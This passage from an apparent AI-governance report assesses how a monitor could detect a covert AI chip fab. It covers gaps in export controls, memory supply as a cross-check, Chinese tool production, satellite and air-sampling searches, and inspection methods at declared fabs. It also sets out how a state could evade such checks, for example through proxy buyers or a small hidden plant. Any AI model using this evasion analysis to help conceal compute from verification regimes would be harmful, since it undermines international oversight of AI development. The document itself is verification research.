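ASML sold 418 lithography machines in 2024, so about 247 went to China in a single year.

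The Committee did not accuse any of the five companies of breaking the law. Much of the trade the controls missed was lawful, so a monitor looking only for violations would have missed it too.

Many restrictions applied to particular buyers rather than to the whole country. In late 2023 the Dutch government stopped ASML from sending its three best immersion models to China. Chinese orders for two of these fell to zero, while orders for an older model that can also print 7 nm chips, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The United States required a licence for the older model only at certain advanced fabs. Other Chinese companies could buy it freely by saying that they made older chips.

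New buyers also replaced restricted ones. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already under restriction fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies that Washington restricted later, by February 2025, rose by $2 billion. The Committee suspects that the second group, which included several fabs linked to Huawei, was standing in for the first. A monitor with Lam's customer list could have noticed the change as it happened, whereas the US government did not add several of the new buyers to its lists until December 2024.

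US rules reduced sales by the three American toolmakers, which sold $786 million of equipment to restricted companies in 2024, 56 percent less than in 2022. But ASML sold such companies $2.98 billion of equipment that year and Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion, because US restrictions on particular buyers mostly don't apply to these two toolmakers. Patel and colleagues write that when the US announces new controls, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, which gives Chinese firms time to order years' worth of tools.

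BIS also approved many sales. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates between 2021 and 2024, and BIS granted 110 and refused 22. The rest were pending or had been returned without a decision. The Committee thinks the approved items were very likely not advanced.

Customs records would not have filled these gaps. A declaration names the importer and the kind of machine, but the machine can go to a warehouse first and to a different fab later. Patel and colleagues raise the possibility that more than $30 billion of imported equipment was diverted to Huawei's network.

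Several of the Committee's recommendations amount to a system for monitoring procurement. It wants exporters to notify BIS of every chipmaking tool they send to China and to sell only to the final user. Toolmakers would fit location trackers to suitable machines and routinely inspect their customers' fabs. The resulting register of machines is worth having even if nothing else changes. However, toolmakers might be reluctant to act as inspectors because they would be reporting on some of their best customers, and a tracker can confirm a scanner's location but not which chips it is used to make.

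A register started now would also omit most of the machines already in China. A fall in sales would be hard to interpret, too. bin.ua puts China at about 20 percent of ASML's earnings in 2026, well below the year before. The drop could mean the controls are working, Chinese fabs are drawing on stockpiles, or they have started buying from Chinese suppliers.

### Memory as a separate check

AI chips use nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the monitor can count HBM to get a second estimate of AI chip production without finding the fab.

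The hidden plant would need about 2.3 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) a year. Patel and colleagues estimate that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips, or about eight per chip. The plant produces enough working dies for 24,000 chips a month and would have to buy memory for all of them, including the quarter that fail in packaging. That comes to 192,000 stacks a month.

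Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that CXMT, China's main maker of ordinary computer memory, would produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. If they are right, the hidden plant would need more than CXMT's entire output. Huawei's known production would have to stop, which would be hard to conceal. This is the clearest check in this section for detecting such a small plant.

The check is much weaker if the state has a stockpile. China's 13 million stacks came from abroad, and Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung had failed to win enough business from Western chip designers and sold to Chinese customers, who passed the memory to Huawei. On 2 December 2024, BIS announced controls on HBM and required full compliance by the end of the month. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between the announcement and that deadline.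 Those shipments alone could supply the hidden plant for three years.

Some memory also arrived after the deadline. Patel and colleagues allege that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with HBM mounted on chips that did not work. Formally, these were exports of chips rather than memory. They say they told the authorities in January 2025 and later published the scheme. They believe it has stopped because the companies' revenues have returned to normal. Checking company accounts in this way is sensible, but it would not expose a trade divided into small amounts among many firms.

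China was expected to exhaust its stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the end of 2025. But a state planning a secret plant could have set some aside, so a monitor could not rely on this forecast without knowing how much had gone into finished chips. Less than a fifth of the stockpile would supply the plant for a year. The state could also use slower kinds of memory, but the resulting chips would be poorly suited to leading AI models.

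CXMT's low output may not last either. It had capacity for just over 250,000 wafers a month in 2025, and Patel and colleagues estimate that less than half of this could yield tens of millions of HBM stacks. It lacked the equipment to convert its lines, but it could still buy tools from Japan for the critical step, which is making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that run through the stacked dies. It had also stockpiled years' worth of other equipment in 2024. Chinese packaging firms are learning to stack the dies, so a monitor would have to watch them too. Once China makes 20 million stacks a year, the plant's 2.3 million would be much easier to hide.

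### When a country makes its own tools

Procurement monitoring works because the suppliers are outside the suspected state. But a state that makes its own tools can equip a fab without buying them abroad, and China has been working toward that since at least 2015.

Chinese toolmakers have made the most progress in etching and deposition. The House Select Committee reports that they had 14 percent of their home market in 2023, up from 6 percent in 2020. Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*, a Vietnamese article from October 2026, reports that Bernstein Research now puts their share at 28 percent. SiCarrier, a state-owned toolmaker with close ties to Huawei, was founded in 2021 and unveiled more than 30 products in 2025. According to Arena, these covered most steps in making a chip, though not lithography.

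Lithography is harder. In July 2026, Reuters reported that a little-known state company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, had begun producing immersion scanners. The report, carried by The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, relies on one unnamed source for the company's identity and on The Information, a technology news site, for the production plan. The first machines were due to reach SMIC, CXMT and another foundry, Hua Hong, during 2026. They need further testing and remain far behind ASML's. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares China's five machines a year with ASML's 130.

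The EUV project is at an earlier stage. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, based on accounts from two people with knowledge of it. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, completed it in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had made no working chips by December 2025, and James describes it the same way in August 2026. Its main weakness is the optics, because the Chinese team has struggled to obtain mirrors as good as those the German company Carl Zeiss makes for ASML's machines.

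A separate startup, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source in October 2026 and claimed an output of just over 15 watts. ASML has used 250-watt sources in production since 2018. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that the company displayed the device switched off and seems to measure its power at a point that gives a higher reading than the one ASML uses. Langdao also says 90 percent of the components are Chinese, but doesn't specify whether that is by number or by value.

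| Input | What China makes itself | When it might stop depending on imports |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools overall | 28% of its market in 2026 | 52% by 2028, according to Bernstein |
| Immersion scanners | About 5 planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027 | Commercial scale in the mid-2030s, according to the AI Futures Project |
| EUV scanners | One prototype | First working chips by 2028 (the government's goal) or 2030 (people close to the project) |
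| EUV light sources | A low-power prototype | Commercial version in three to five years, according to Langdao |
| HBM | About 2 million stacks forecast for 2026 | A constraint for "the next few years", according to Patel and colleagues |
| Top-quality optics and photoresist | Not enough at the required quality | No firm date |

*'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article from ChinaTechNews, treats Aishengna's first machines as an embarrassment for the AI Futures Project, which had published its forecast only a month earlier. That seems premature, because five untested machines are far from commercial scale and a fab can take many months to qualify a new scanner for production. The EUV dates also deserve some scepticism, because a first working chip can come long before commercial production. ASML built its first prototype in 2001 and told Reuters that the first commercial chips came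 in 2019, although China has the advantage of knowing that the technology works.

For a monitor, China's first few working immersion scanners matter more than commercial scale, because the hidden plant needs only one or two, and no EUV machines. Two Chinese scanners would be enough even if they ran at half the assumed speed, and Aishengna hopes to build 20 in 2027. The plant's owner would accept slow, unreliable machines that a commercial foundry would send back. China could therefore equip a small secret fab several years before it could replace ASML, perhaps as early as 2027 if the machines work at all.

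The monitor can track components instead of whole machines. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other firms, according to the House Select Committee, and ASML depends on Zeiss alone for its critical optics. bin.ua reports that some critical parts of the new Chinese scanners still come from Japan, and that late deliveries from Chinese suppliers are holding back production. A list of who buys such parts would give some idea of how many scanners China can build. But export controls on parts are patchy. According to Patel and colleagues, VAT Group, a Swiss maker of vacuum equipment, can still sell to Chinese toolmakers.

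Used equipment is also hard to track, because the original maker may have no record of the latest owner. Reuters' sources say the Shenzhen team took parts from old ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the real buyer. They also say the prototype contains restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was unaware of this, and Nikon declined to comment. Reuters found old ASML lithography equipment in Chinese online auctions as recently as October 2025.

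The monitor also can't assume that it knows every toolmaker. Aishengna was founded in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital, but it has no website and wasn't publicly known until July 2026. If an agreement required states to declare their tool factories and admit inspectors, counting 20 scanners a year leaving a factory would be one of the inspectors' easier tasks. Without that access, an export-control monitor would have to infer the number from purchases of parts or learn it from an insider.

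## Searching for an unreported fab

Purchase records may miss a plant that uses Chinese or second-hand machines, so the monitor would also have to look for the plant itself. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends surveillance of industrial development to spot new AI chip fabs, and Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a fab's visual and thermal signatures from a distance. However, most of the detailed work on such signatures is about data centres, which are rather different buildings from fabs. How well a search would work depends on how much of a fab is visible from outside and how many other factories look the same.

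### The building

TSMC's Fab 18 in Taiwan is a useful yardstick because its dimensions are public. TSMC planned the first three phases to process more than a million wafers a year, with 160,000 m² of cleanroom (the filtered space where the chipmaking machines stand) and 950,000 m² of total floor space. The hidden plant in the example starts 2,000 wafers a month, or 24,000 a year, which is 2.4 percent of Fab 18's planned output. At the same ratio of space to output, it would need about 4,000 m² of cleanroom, a little over half a football pitch, and 23,000 m² of total floor space. The real figures would be higher because a small fab needs more machines relative to its output, but even a plant twice that size would be no bigger than a large warehouse.

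A fab is easiest to recognise during construction. Filtered air flows down through the cleanroom and out through a concrete floor full of holes, called a waffle slab, to the pumps and pipes below. The floor also has to be very stiff, since slight vibrations blur the patterns that the lithography machines print. Satellites can photograph this floor until the roof goes on. Display factories have similar floors, so finding a waffle slab narrows the search but doesn't confirm that the building is a fab.

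Construction also takes a long time. TSMC broke ground on Fab 18 in January 2018 and began volume production in 2020, while its first plant in Arizona took from 2021 to late 2024. *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* (Glaser and Niemeyer, 2021) reports that satellite constellations can already photograph the whole planet every day. The best commercial satellites show details about 30 cm across, radar satellites can image the ground through most cloud, and software can flag changes for an analyst to examine. A two-year project would therefore give the monitor hundreds of chances to notice it. Construction is the only stage that gives a comfortable warning, because the hidden plant would need only about four months to make 10,000 H100-equivalents once it started its first wafers.

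A state could shorten this stage by taking over an existing chip or display factory, which already has the right floor and much of the plumbing. The work might look like an ordinary refurbishment from above.

### Power, water and gases

TSMC also publishes its energy and water use. In 2023 it used about 25 terawatt-hours of energy, nearly all electricity, and about 100 million cubic metres of water, and shipped the equivalent of about 12 million 300 mm wafers. That is about 2,100 kilowatt-hours and 8 cubic metres of water per wafer, averaged over old and new processes.

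At those rates, the hidden plant would draw about 6 megawatts (MW) and use about 550 cubic metres of water a day, roughly the household use of 3,000 people. A small plant would be less efficient, because around half of a fab's electricity runs the air handling, cooling and pumps, and much of that load stays the same even when the fab processes few wafers. A range of 6 to 12 MW seems reasonable.

| Sign | Hidden plant | Sensor and range | Innocent plants that look the same |
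|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4,000 to 8,000 m² of cleanroom, two years or more | Satellites, at any location | Display factories, older-generation fabs |
| Air handling and exhaust treatment | Large air units, scrubbers and stacks | Satellites that show details of 50 cm or less | Drug, battery and display factories |
| Electricity and heat | 6 to 12 MW, day and night | Infrared satellites, at any location; the utility's meters | Data centres, cold stores, cryptocurrency mines |
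| Water supply | 550 m³ a day, plus a purification plant | The utility's meters; satellites can see outdoor tanks | Breweries, drug factories, laundries |
| Waste water | Most of the water supply, with fluoride and developer chemicals | Samples from the sewer or outfall, before other water dilutes them | Display factories, older-generation fabs |
| Nitrogen | About 2,000 m³ an hour | Satellites can see tanks and gas plants | Metal, glass and food factories |
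| Chemical deliveries | Acids, solvents and toxic gases by road | Cameras near the gate; satellites only by luck | Solar-cell and chemical factories |
| Fluorinated gases | Perhaps half a tonne a year | Air samples within about 10 km | Display factories, solar-cell factories, other fabs |

The nitrogen figure is the roughest in the table. It is based on gas suppliers' statements that a large fab can use 50,000 cubic metres an hour, and on the assumption that such a fab starts 50,000 wafers a month. The hidden plant could get its 2,000 cubic metres an hour from a small on-site gas plant or from about three road tankers of liquid nitrogen a day.

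At 6 to 12 MW, the plant is near the smallest size that researchers have detected from space. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. They attribute this to cooling towers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A data centre of that power fits in about 2,000 m², and a row of cooling towers is unusual for a building that small. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. The hidden plant would probably fall in the larger group, so its cooling towers would look normal.

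Heat doesn't reliably identify a fab either, because many factories are warm. Infrared sensors can detect it, and ordinary photographs can reveal it in winter by showing roofs where snow doesn't settle, as Baker mentions in his account of the search for secret enrichment plants. He calls such satellite evidence suggestive, because it usually also has an innocent explanation.

Power lines are more useful for finding large plants. Scher and colleagues note that public satellite images show the lines running to aluminium smelters and desalination plants. A fab that started 50,000 wafers a month would draw about 145 MW and need similar lines. The hidden plant could use an ordinary industrial connection, perhaps underground. The utility would still have a record of a heavy, steady load, but it would have similar records for many other customers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 cryptocurrency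 mines in the United States alone, some as large as 500 MW. A monitor would also need the utility's cooperation, which the suspected government could refuse or fake.

The chips would be much harder to hide than the fab once someone switched them on. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 MW, so running a year of the hidden plant's output would take about 130 MW, in one data centre or several. This casts some doubt on their argument that a covert fab would be easier to find than the data centres that matter at the same threshold. The fab's building may be easier to find, because it is bigger and more complicated, but its electricity use is not, because the plant draws about as much as a data centre of 10,000 H100s and makes 13 times that much computing power every year.

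Commercial satellites are already sharp enough for most of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that analysts can identify substations, backup generators and cooling towers in images with 50 cm resolution. It also notes that layouts vary a lot and that some substations are indoors, particularly in hot countries. Warehouses are a common look-alike, and the paper's rule is that a huge building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably one. A fab would be easy to tell from a warehouse by its gas tanks, scrubbers and separate sheds for flammable gases. A display factory would have all of these too, and no one seems to have published a test of how well analysts can distinguish one from a fab.

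### Older-generation fabs

A fab that makes older chips is the hardest facility to distinguish from an unreported AI chip fab, because it needs the same cleanroom, water, gases and exhaust treatment, and many of the same machines. The unreported fab uses DUV machines, so it lacks the high electricity use that might reveal a plant with EUV lithography, where each scanner needs around a megawatt. Its wafers pass through the scanners more often than 28 nm wafers would, which raises the electricity used per wafer, but a monitor can't calculate that figure from the plant's total electricity use without knowing the number of wafers.

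A state could build an AI chip plant openly and register it as a maker of car chips. Satellites could photograph the plant, but to find out which chips it made, someone would have to go inside or talk to a person who had.

An agreement could make this harder by requiring states to declare every fab, whatever it makes. The monitor would then search for any fab missing from the list, and inspectors visiting a suspected site would only have to establish that it was a fab. The MIRI draft partly takes this approach by defining advanced chips broadly, as those at 28 nm or better. Covering more fabs would mean many more plants to inspect, and the display factories would still cause false alarms.

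### Sampling the air

A fab's exhaust is more distinctive than its building. Fabs etch wafers with fluorinated gases such as carbon tetrafluoride (CF₄) and clean their deposition machines with nitrogen trifluoride (NF₃). Burners on the exhaust destroy most of the gas, but some escapes. These gases have almost no natural sources and stay in the air for centuries or longer.

Scientists have already used air samples to detect a secret industrial violation in China. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, ended reported production of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air had been falling only half as fast since 2012 as before. The most likely explanation was new emissions of about 13,000 tonnes a year. The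 global measurements suggested that the source was in eastern Asia but could not show which country it was in.

In 2019, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues narrowed down where the emissions came from, using frequent measurements from two stations, Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and Hateruma in southern Japan. For each measurement, they used a weather model to trace the air's path over the previous days. If readings were high whenever the wind had crossed a certain region, that region was probably a source. The team then calculated the map of emissions that best fitted all the readings.

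Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. It accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the global rise, and the scientists couldn't locate the rest because monitoring stations covered most of the world poorly.

Shandong and Hebei together are about the size of Germany, and the stations did not identify any individual factory. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted foam companies in China, and 18 of them in ten provinces said they used CFC-11. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their pre-2013 level. This kind of monitoring can work, but about six years passed between the first extra emissions and the map.

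Finding one fab would be far harder. The chip industry's trade associations set an emissions target for 2020 of 0.22 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per square centimetre of wafer. At that rate, the hidden plant would emit about 3,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. If all of it were CF₄, which warms the climate around 7,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, it would weigh about half a tonne. The margin of error in the CFC-11 study was 6,000 times that weight.

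A hidden plant's emissions would also mix with those from many other sources. China emits around 8,000 tonnes of CF₄ a year, much of it from aluminium smelters. Jooil Kim and colleagues showed in 2014 that a monitoring network can partly separate emissions from smelters and chip plants, because the two emit CF₄ and a related gas, C₂F₆, in different proportions. This gives a total for the emissions of a region's chip industry. NF₃ would be a cleaner signal because smelters don't emit it, but display and solar-cell factories do.

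A sampler close to the plant would have a much better chance. A standard formula for a plume near the ground gives the concentration directly downwind:

C ≈ Q ÷ (π σ_y σ_z u)

Q is the rate of emission, u is the wind speed, and σ_y and σ_z measure how far the plume has spread sideways and upwards. For half a tonne of CF₄ a year and a steady wind of 3 metres a second over open ground, the plume would add about 200 parts per trillion at 1 km and 6 at 10 km. At 100 km, where the plume has filled the lower atmosphere, it would add about 0.1. The normal level is just under 90 parts per trillion, and the best laboratory instruments can detect differences of a few tenths. The practical range is therefore about 10 km, and less if the plant treats its exhaust unusually well. Gosan is far outside that range, about 500 km from the Chinese coast.

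Nobody appears to have proposed or tested air sampling as a way to find a secret fab. Koopmanschap and Barten classify the detection methods in eight proposals for AI agreements. The physical methods they list are satellites, aircraft, power monitoring, geophysical sensing and signal interception, and air sampling is not among them.

Nuclear inspectors have considered the idea for much longer. The IAEA's 1997 Additional Protocol allows air, water and soil sampling over wide areas, but as of 2021 its Board of Governors had not approved the method. Glaser and Niemeyer describe an early study which found that air samples would probably detect more than the other kinds, though a network could be very expensive. Plants that separate plutonium would be among the easiest to find, and gas-centrifuge plants the hardest. To pick out an unknown source, the model also needs data on what the declared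 plants emit. Operators of plutonium plants have been reluctant to publish daily or hourly figures, and chipmakers would probably be just as reluctant, since their emissions reveal something about their output.

Air sampling is more promising for checking a building that the monitor already suspects. A van on a public road, or a drone if the agreement allowed one, could sample the air on several days and compare it with air from upwind. A clear rise in NF₃ near a supposed warehouse would justify an inspection, but the same rise would mean little in an industrial district full of fabs and display factories. Sampling could also help confirm that a fab is shut. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests satellite images and electricity monitoring for that task.

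### Huawei's network

The best-known secret fabs are those Huawei is said to have built after the United States put it on the Entity List in 2019. In August 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, warned that Huawei was building hidden chip plants across China. According to TRT World, which relayed Bloomberg's report, the association said Huawei had moved into chip production in 2022, had acquired at least two existing plants and was building three more. The association put Huawei's state funding at about $30 billion.

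Huawei allegedly registered the plants under other companies' names, which would let it buy American equipment indirectly. Mobile World Live, a telecoms news site, notes that the association's members include Samsung, TSMC, Intel and ASML. Some members sell to Chinese fabs and others compete with those fabs, so the association was well placed to hear about such a network and had an interest in the outcome. BIS replied that it was not surprised Huawei had sought state support, and that it was watching the situation.

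The US government already knew about part of the network, and in December 2022 it had put PXW, a Shenzhen company building an advanced fab, on the Entity List. In October 2024 Patel and colleagues published a partial family tree of companies they believed Huawei controlled, many of which were still not on the list. They estimated the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking tools that year, 27 percent more than in 2023. That would make Huawei the world's fourth-largest buyer, up from almost nothing in 2022. More than half of the equipment came from American companies.

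Their satellite images showed unlisted plants next to listed ones. Pengjin, an unlisted startup that said it made gallium nitride chips, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW. Pensun, another unlisted company, had a new fab next to SMIC. At SMIC, an enclosed bridge with an automated track joined a listed fab to one that could import tools freely because it officially made older chips. Patel and colleagues argue that the two buildings are in effect one fab. The images can't show what crosses the bridge, but they do show that separate rules for the two buildings were unlikely to work.

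In December 2024 BIS added Pensun, SwaySure (a memory company), SiEn (a chipmaker in Qingdao) and the toolmaker SiCarrier to the Entity List. This was 16 months after the association's warning and about two years after construction began at some of the sites.

In May 2025, the Financial Times published satellite images of three plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, the city where Huawei has its headquarters. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China* reports that construction started in 2022 and that the plants share a distinctive style. People with knowledge of one site told the Financial Times that Huawei ran it and would make 7 nm phone and Ascend AI processors there. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* adds that Planet Labs, a commercial satellite company, supplied the images and that SiCarrier and SwaySure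 each ran one of the other two plants.

Even the identity of Huawei's own plant is disputed. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, cites sources who think the site belongs to SWX, which seems to be an abbreviation of SwaySure's Chinese name. DIGITIMES also counts nine fabs at SiEn, PXW and Pensun. It reports that a satellite image analysis by The Elec, a South Korean news site, suggests SWX has three fabs, one of which uses only Chinese tools from SiCarrier.

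Company records don't settle who controls SiCarrier either. Sinocities' *China's Chip Cities* reports that China's corporate registry lists an investment fund owned by the city of Shenzhen as the company's sole owner, but the US Commerce Department lists "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" as one of its other names. Both records could be accurate, since the city may own a company that Huawei runs.

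The buildings stood in plain sight in a big city, next to other chip plants, and anyone who bought the images could have watched them go up from 2022. But outsiders had trouble learning who controlled the plants, what they would make and how much equipment was inside. The Financial Times needed people to tell it who ran the site, and it needed to supplement the photographs with its own visits near the sites.

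The images helped little with that last question, as the range of equipment estimates shows. The $7.3 billion for 2024 and the growth rate imply about $13 billion for 2023 and 2024 together. A year later, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei had bought more than $9 billion of tools, including some to copy. Their figure for possible diversion to the network is $30 billion. These figures may cover different years and companies, but a threefold range is wide for some of the most closely watched buildings in the industry. The uncertainty could matter a lot, because the same 2025 article cites reports that fabs staffed by Huawei employees could together produce more than SMIC in 2026.

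The Shenzhen case is mostly a warning for export controls. Under a treaty that required every fab to be declared, a false owner's name would not help, and someone would have to hide the plant itself or lie about what it made. Nobody seems to have tried to hide the Shenzhen plants, so how quickly the images revealed them does not indicate how quickly a monitor would find a plant that a state had worked to hide.

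### Could a secret fab hide in a large industry?

Scher and Thiergart think, with good reason, that building a chip supply chain in secret would be very difficult. An advanced fab needs specialised equipment and experienced engineers who would otherwise be working somewhere else. Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert production of frontier chips to stay infeasible for the next few years.

But in a state with a large chip industry, only the fab itself needs to be secret, because the open supply chain can provide everything else. The engineers, gas companies and chemical suppliers that serve known fabs could also serve the secret one, and a few extra tankers would attract no attention. MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, reports that China has the world's largest capacity for making older chips. China had several dozen fabs in operation in early 2024 and about 20 more under construction.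 The Huawei plants show how easily another fab can blend in with those around it.

The size of the industry also affects how many false alarms the monitor must deal with. The real numbers have not been measured, but suppose a country has 2,000 industrial sites that could be mistaken for a fab from above, and one of them is a secret fab. If analysts recognise a real fab 90 percent of the time and wrongly flag 5 percent of the other sites, they would probably flag the secret fab along with about 100 other sites. An inspectorate with the right to visit suspect sites could check them all in a year or two, though the fab might pass its deadline first. An export-control agency would need a tip from an insider or an intelligence service to shorten the list.

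In a country with no chip industry, the list might have five sites, and a waffle slab or a set of gas tanks would be hard to explain. The claim that a secret fab is very difficult is therefore convincing for most of the world. It is weakest for China, and would also be weak for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea or Japan if one of them were the suspect. These are also the places with the people who could make a secret fab work.

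The AI Futures Project tried to model covert AI projects for its Plan A scenario. *Additional Research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about such projects and still have "substantial uncertainty", though they think more work could improve the analysis a good deal.

Some of that work would be cheap. Researchers could show analysts unlabeled satellite images of known fabs, display factories and solar-cell plants, and measure how often the analysts can tell them apart. They could also drive an air sampler past a few fabs whose output is public. Governments can start building a record now, since commercial satellite companies keep their old images. If a tip in 2028 points to a particular building, the monitor can check the archive to see whether the building ever had a waffle slab, when the gas tanks arrived and how long it has been running.

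## Checking the buildings and machines of a known fab

When a state has declared a fab, inspectors know where it is, but they still have to find out how many wafers it could process, how advanced those wafers could be, and whether the declaration leaves anything out. Wasil and colleagues suggest measuring floor area and counting lithography machines, but these measures give only a rough upper limit on output. For a tighter limit, inspectors need a plan of every room and a list of every machine.

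### The floor plan and the tool list

The IAEA requires states to report the design of their nuclear facilities, including floor plans. Its inspectors check the designs during and after construction, by eye and with simple measuring tools, satellite images and sometimes equipment that can detect underground spaces or changes to a room. Baker suggests doing the same at fabs, mainly to find secret rooms.

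Most chipmaking machines need power, gases, exhaust ducts and vacuum pumps, and the pumps usually stand on the floor below. Inspectors can walk through that floor and match the pumps to the machines above. The operator should have to explain any pipe or wafer-carrying track that disappears into a wall with no declared room behind it. These checks are much easier before builders close up the walls and ceilings, so the first visits should come during construction.

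In the tool list, the operator would report each machine's maker, model, serial number and position. Inspectors would compare the list with the machines and with the toolmakers' sales records. The United States and the Soviet Union used serial numbers in a similar way to track missiles. A serial number plate is easy to copy, though, and Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers on chips would not stop a determined cheat. Inspectors should also check the separate serial numbers on a scanner's laser and lens.

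A large fab can have a thousand machines or more, too many to examine closely on every visit. Baker gives a formula for sampling AI chips that also works for machines. To have a probability p of finding at least one false entry, when M of the N entries are false, inspectors must check about:

n ≈ ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

If 20 of 1,000 entries are false, checking 114 machines gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If only one entry is false, inspectors would have to check about 900 machines for the same chance. One or two immersion scanners could be enough for the small hidden plant described earlier, so inspectors should check every scanner and sample the other machines.

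A missing machine matters as much as an extra one, because it may now be in an unreported fab. A machine that officially belongs to another company is also a warning sign. The Express Tribune reported that in September 2025 the US government put two Chinese companies on the Entity List for acquiring equipment for SMIC plants in Beijing. The plants were already on the list and would probably not have received licences themselves. Sales records would show the intermediary as the buyer, but an inspector in the plant could read the machine's serial number and ask how it got there.

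Asking for so much detail is useful even if the operator lies, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. Baker cites Syria, which told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration.

### Finding the slowest step

A wafer passes through each type of machine many times. As with scanners, the limit for each type is the number of wafers its machines can process in a month, divided by the number of passes each wafer needs. The lowest of these limits is the capacity of the whole fab. The table shows an invented fab that makes 28 nm chips, with every machine running for all 730 hours of the month.

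| Machine type | Number | Wafers an hour, each | Passes per wafer | Limit, wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | 3 | 150 | 15 | 21,900 |
| Dry scanners | 4 | 200 | 25 | 23,400 |
| Etchers | 50 | 40 | 60 | 24,300 |
| Ion implanters | 8 | 100 | 30 | 19,500 |

Here the ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts, limit the plant to 19,500 wafers. An inspector who counted only scanners would overestimate its capacity by about 12 percent. One more implanter would raise the limit to 21,900, so inspectors need to repeat the calculation whenever the operator adds machines, even if the building hasn't changed. They should also repeat the floor-plan check after any construction.

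Capacity also depends on what the plant makes. If a 7 nm wafer needs 50 immersion exposures, as assumed earlier, the same three scanners could process about 6,600 a month. Inspectors should therefore calculate one limit for the declared process and another for the most advanced process the machines could run.

The estimate will still be imprecise because machines stop for maintenance, engineers find ways to speed them up, and the operator knows the number of passes better than the inspector does. At a plant with a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month, a 15 percent error would be 7,500 wafers, nearly four times the output of the small hidden plant. So a tool inventory could expose a large false declaration, but it couldn't rule out a secret product line at a big fab.

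### Instruments that record tool use

Inspectors can reduce this uncertainty by measuring how much the machines run, using instruments that Baker suggests attaching to machines or power supplies. The IAEA already uses unattended equipment, such as item counters and radiation detectors, at some nuclear facilities.

The immersion scanner is the obvious machine to start with. It prints patterns with a pulsed laser, and each exposure of a wafer takes a fairly predictable number of pulses. Cymer, the ASML subsidiary that makes many of these lasers, sells a service plan priced by the pulse, so pulses are already counted on some machines. An inspectorate could use the supplier's count or install its own sensor to count them.

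Suppose a fab reports 15,300 wafers a month, all at 28 nm. At 15 immersion exposures each, its scanners should make about 230,000 exposures. If 2,000 of the wafers were really 7 nm, the total would be about 300,000, or 30 percent more, which would be hard to pass off as test wafers and repeated work. At a fab reporting 50,000 wafers, the same 2,000 would add only 9 percent. The comparison also works only if the number of wafers is correct, which inspectors have to check separately by counting wafers and dies.

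Fabs also keep electronic records of the machines and settings used for each batch of wafers. Inspectors would learn far more from these records than from a pulse counter, but the operator could edit them, and the settings are among a chipmaker's most valuable secrets. A sensible compromise might be to have an independent sensor report only a total and ask the operator to show that its own records add up to the same number.

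The inspectors would also need to be able to trust their sensor. Nuclear inspectors put tamper-indicating devices on their cameras, authenticate the data and test equipment with calibration materials. These methods could all work in a fab, though operators would probably resist having anything attached to a machine worth tens of millions of dollars. A meter on the power cable would be less intrusive but would measure exposures less accurately.

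### Watching every exit

Inspectors can watch what leaves a plant instead of measuring what happens inside it. In perimeter portal continuous monitoring, large objects may leave only through a few exits, or portals, which inspectors watch day and night. According to Baker, the United States and the Soviet Union did this at three missile assembly plants.

The practice began with the INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, a banned missile, and kept assembling the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile that looked similar in its canister. American monitors had to make sure no SS-20s left the plant among the SS-25s. Soviet monitors watched a rocket plant in Magna, Utah.

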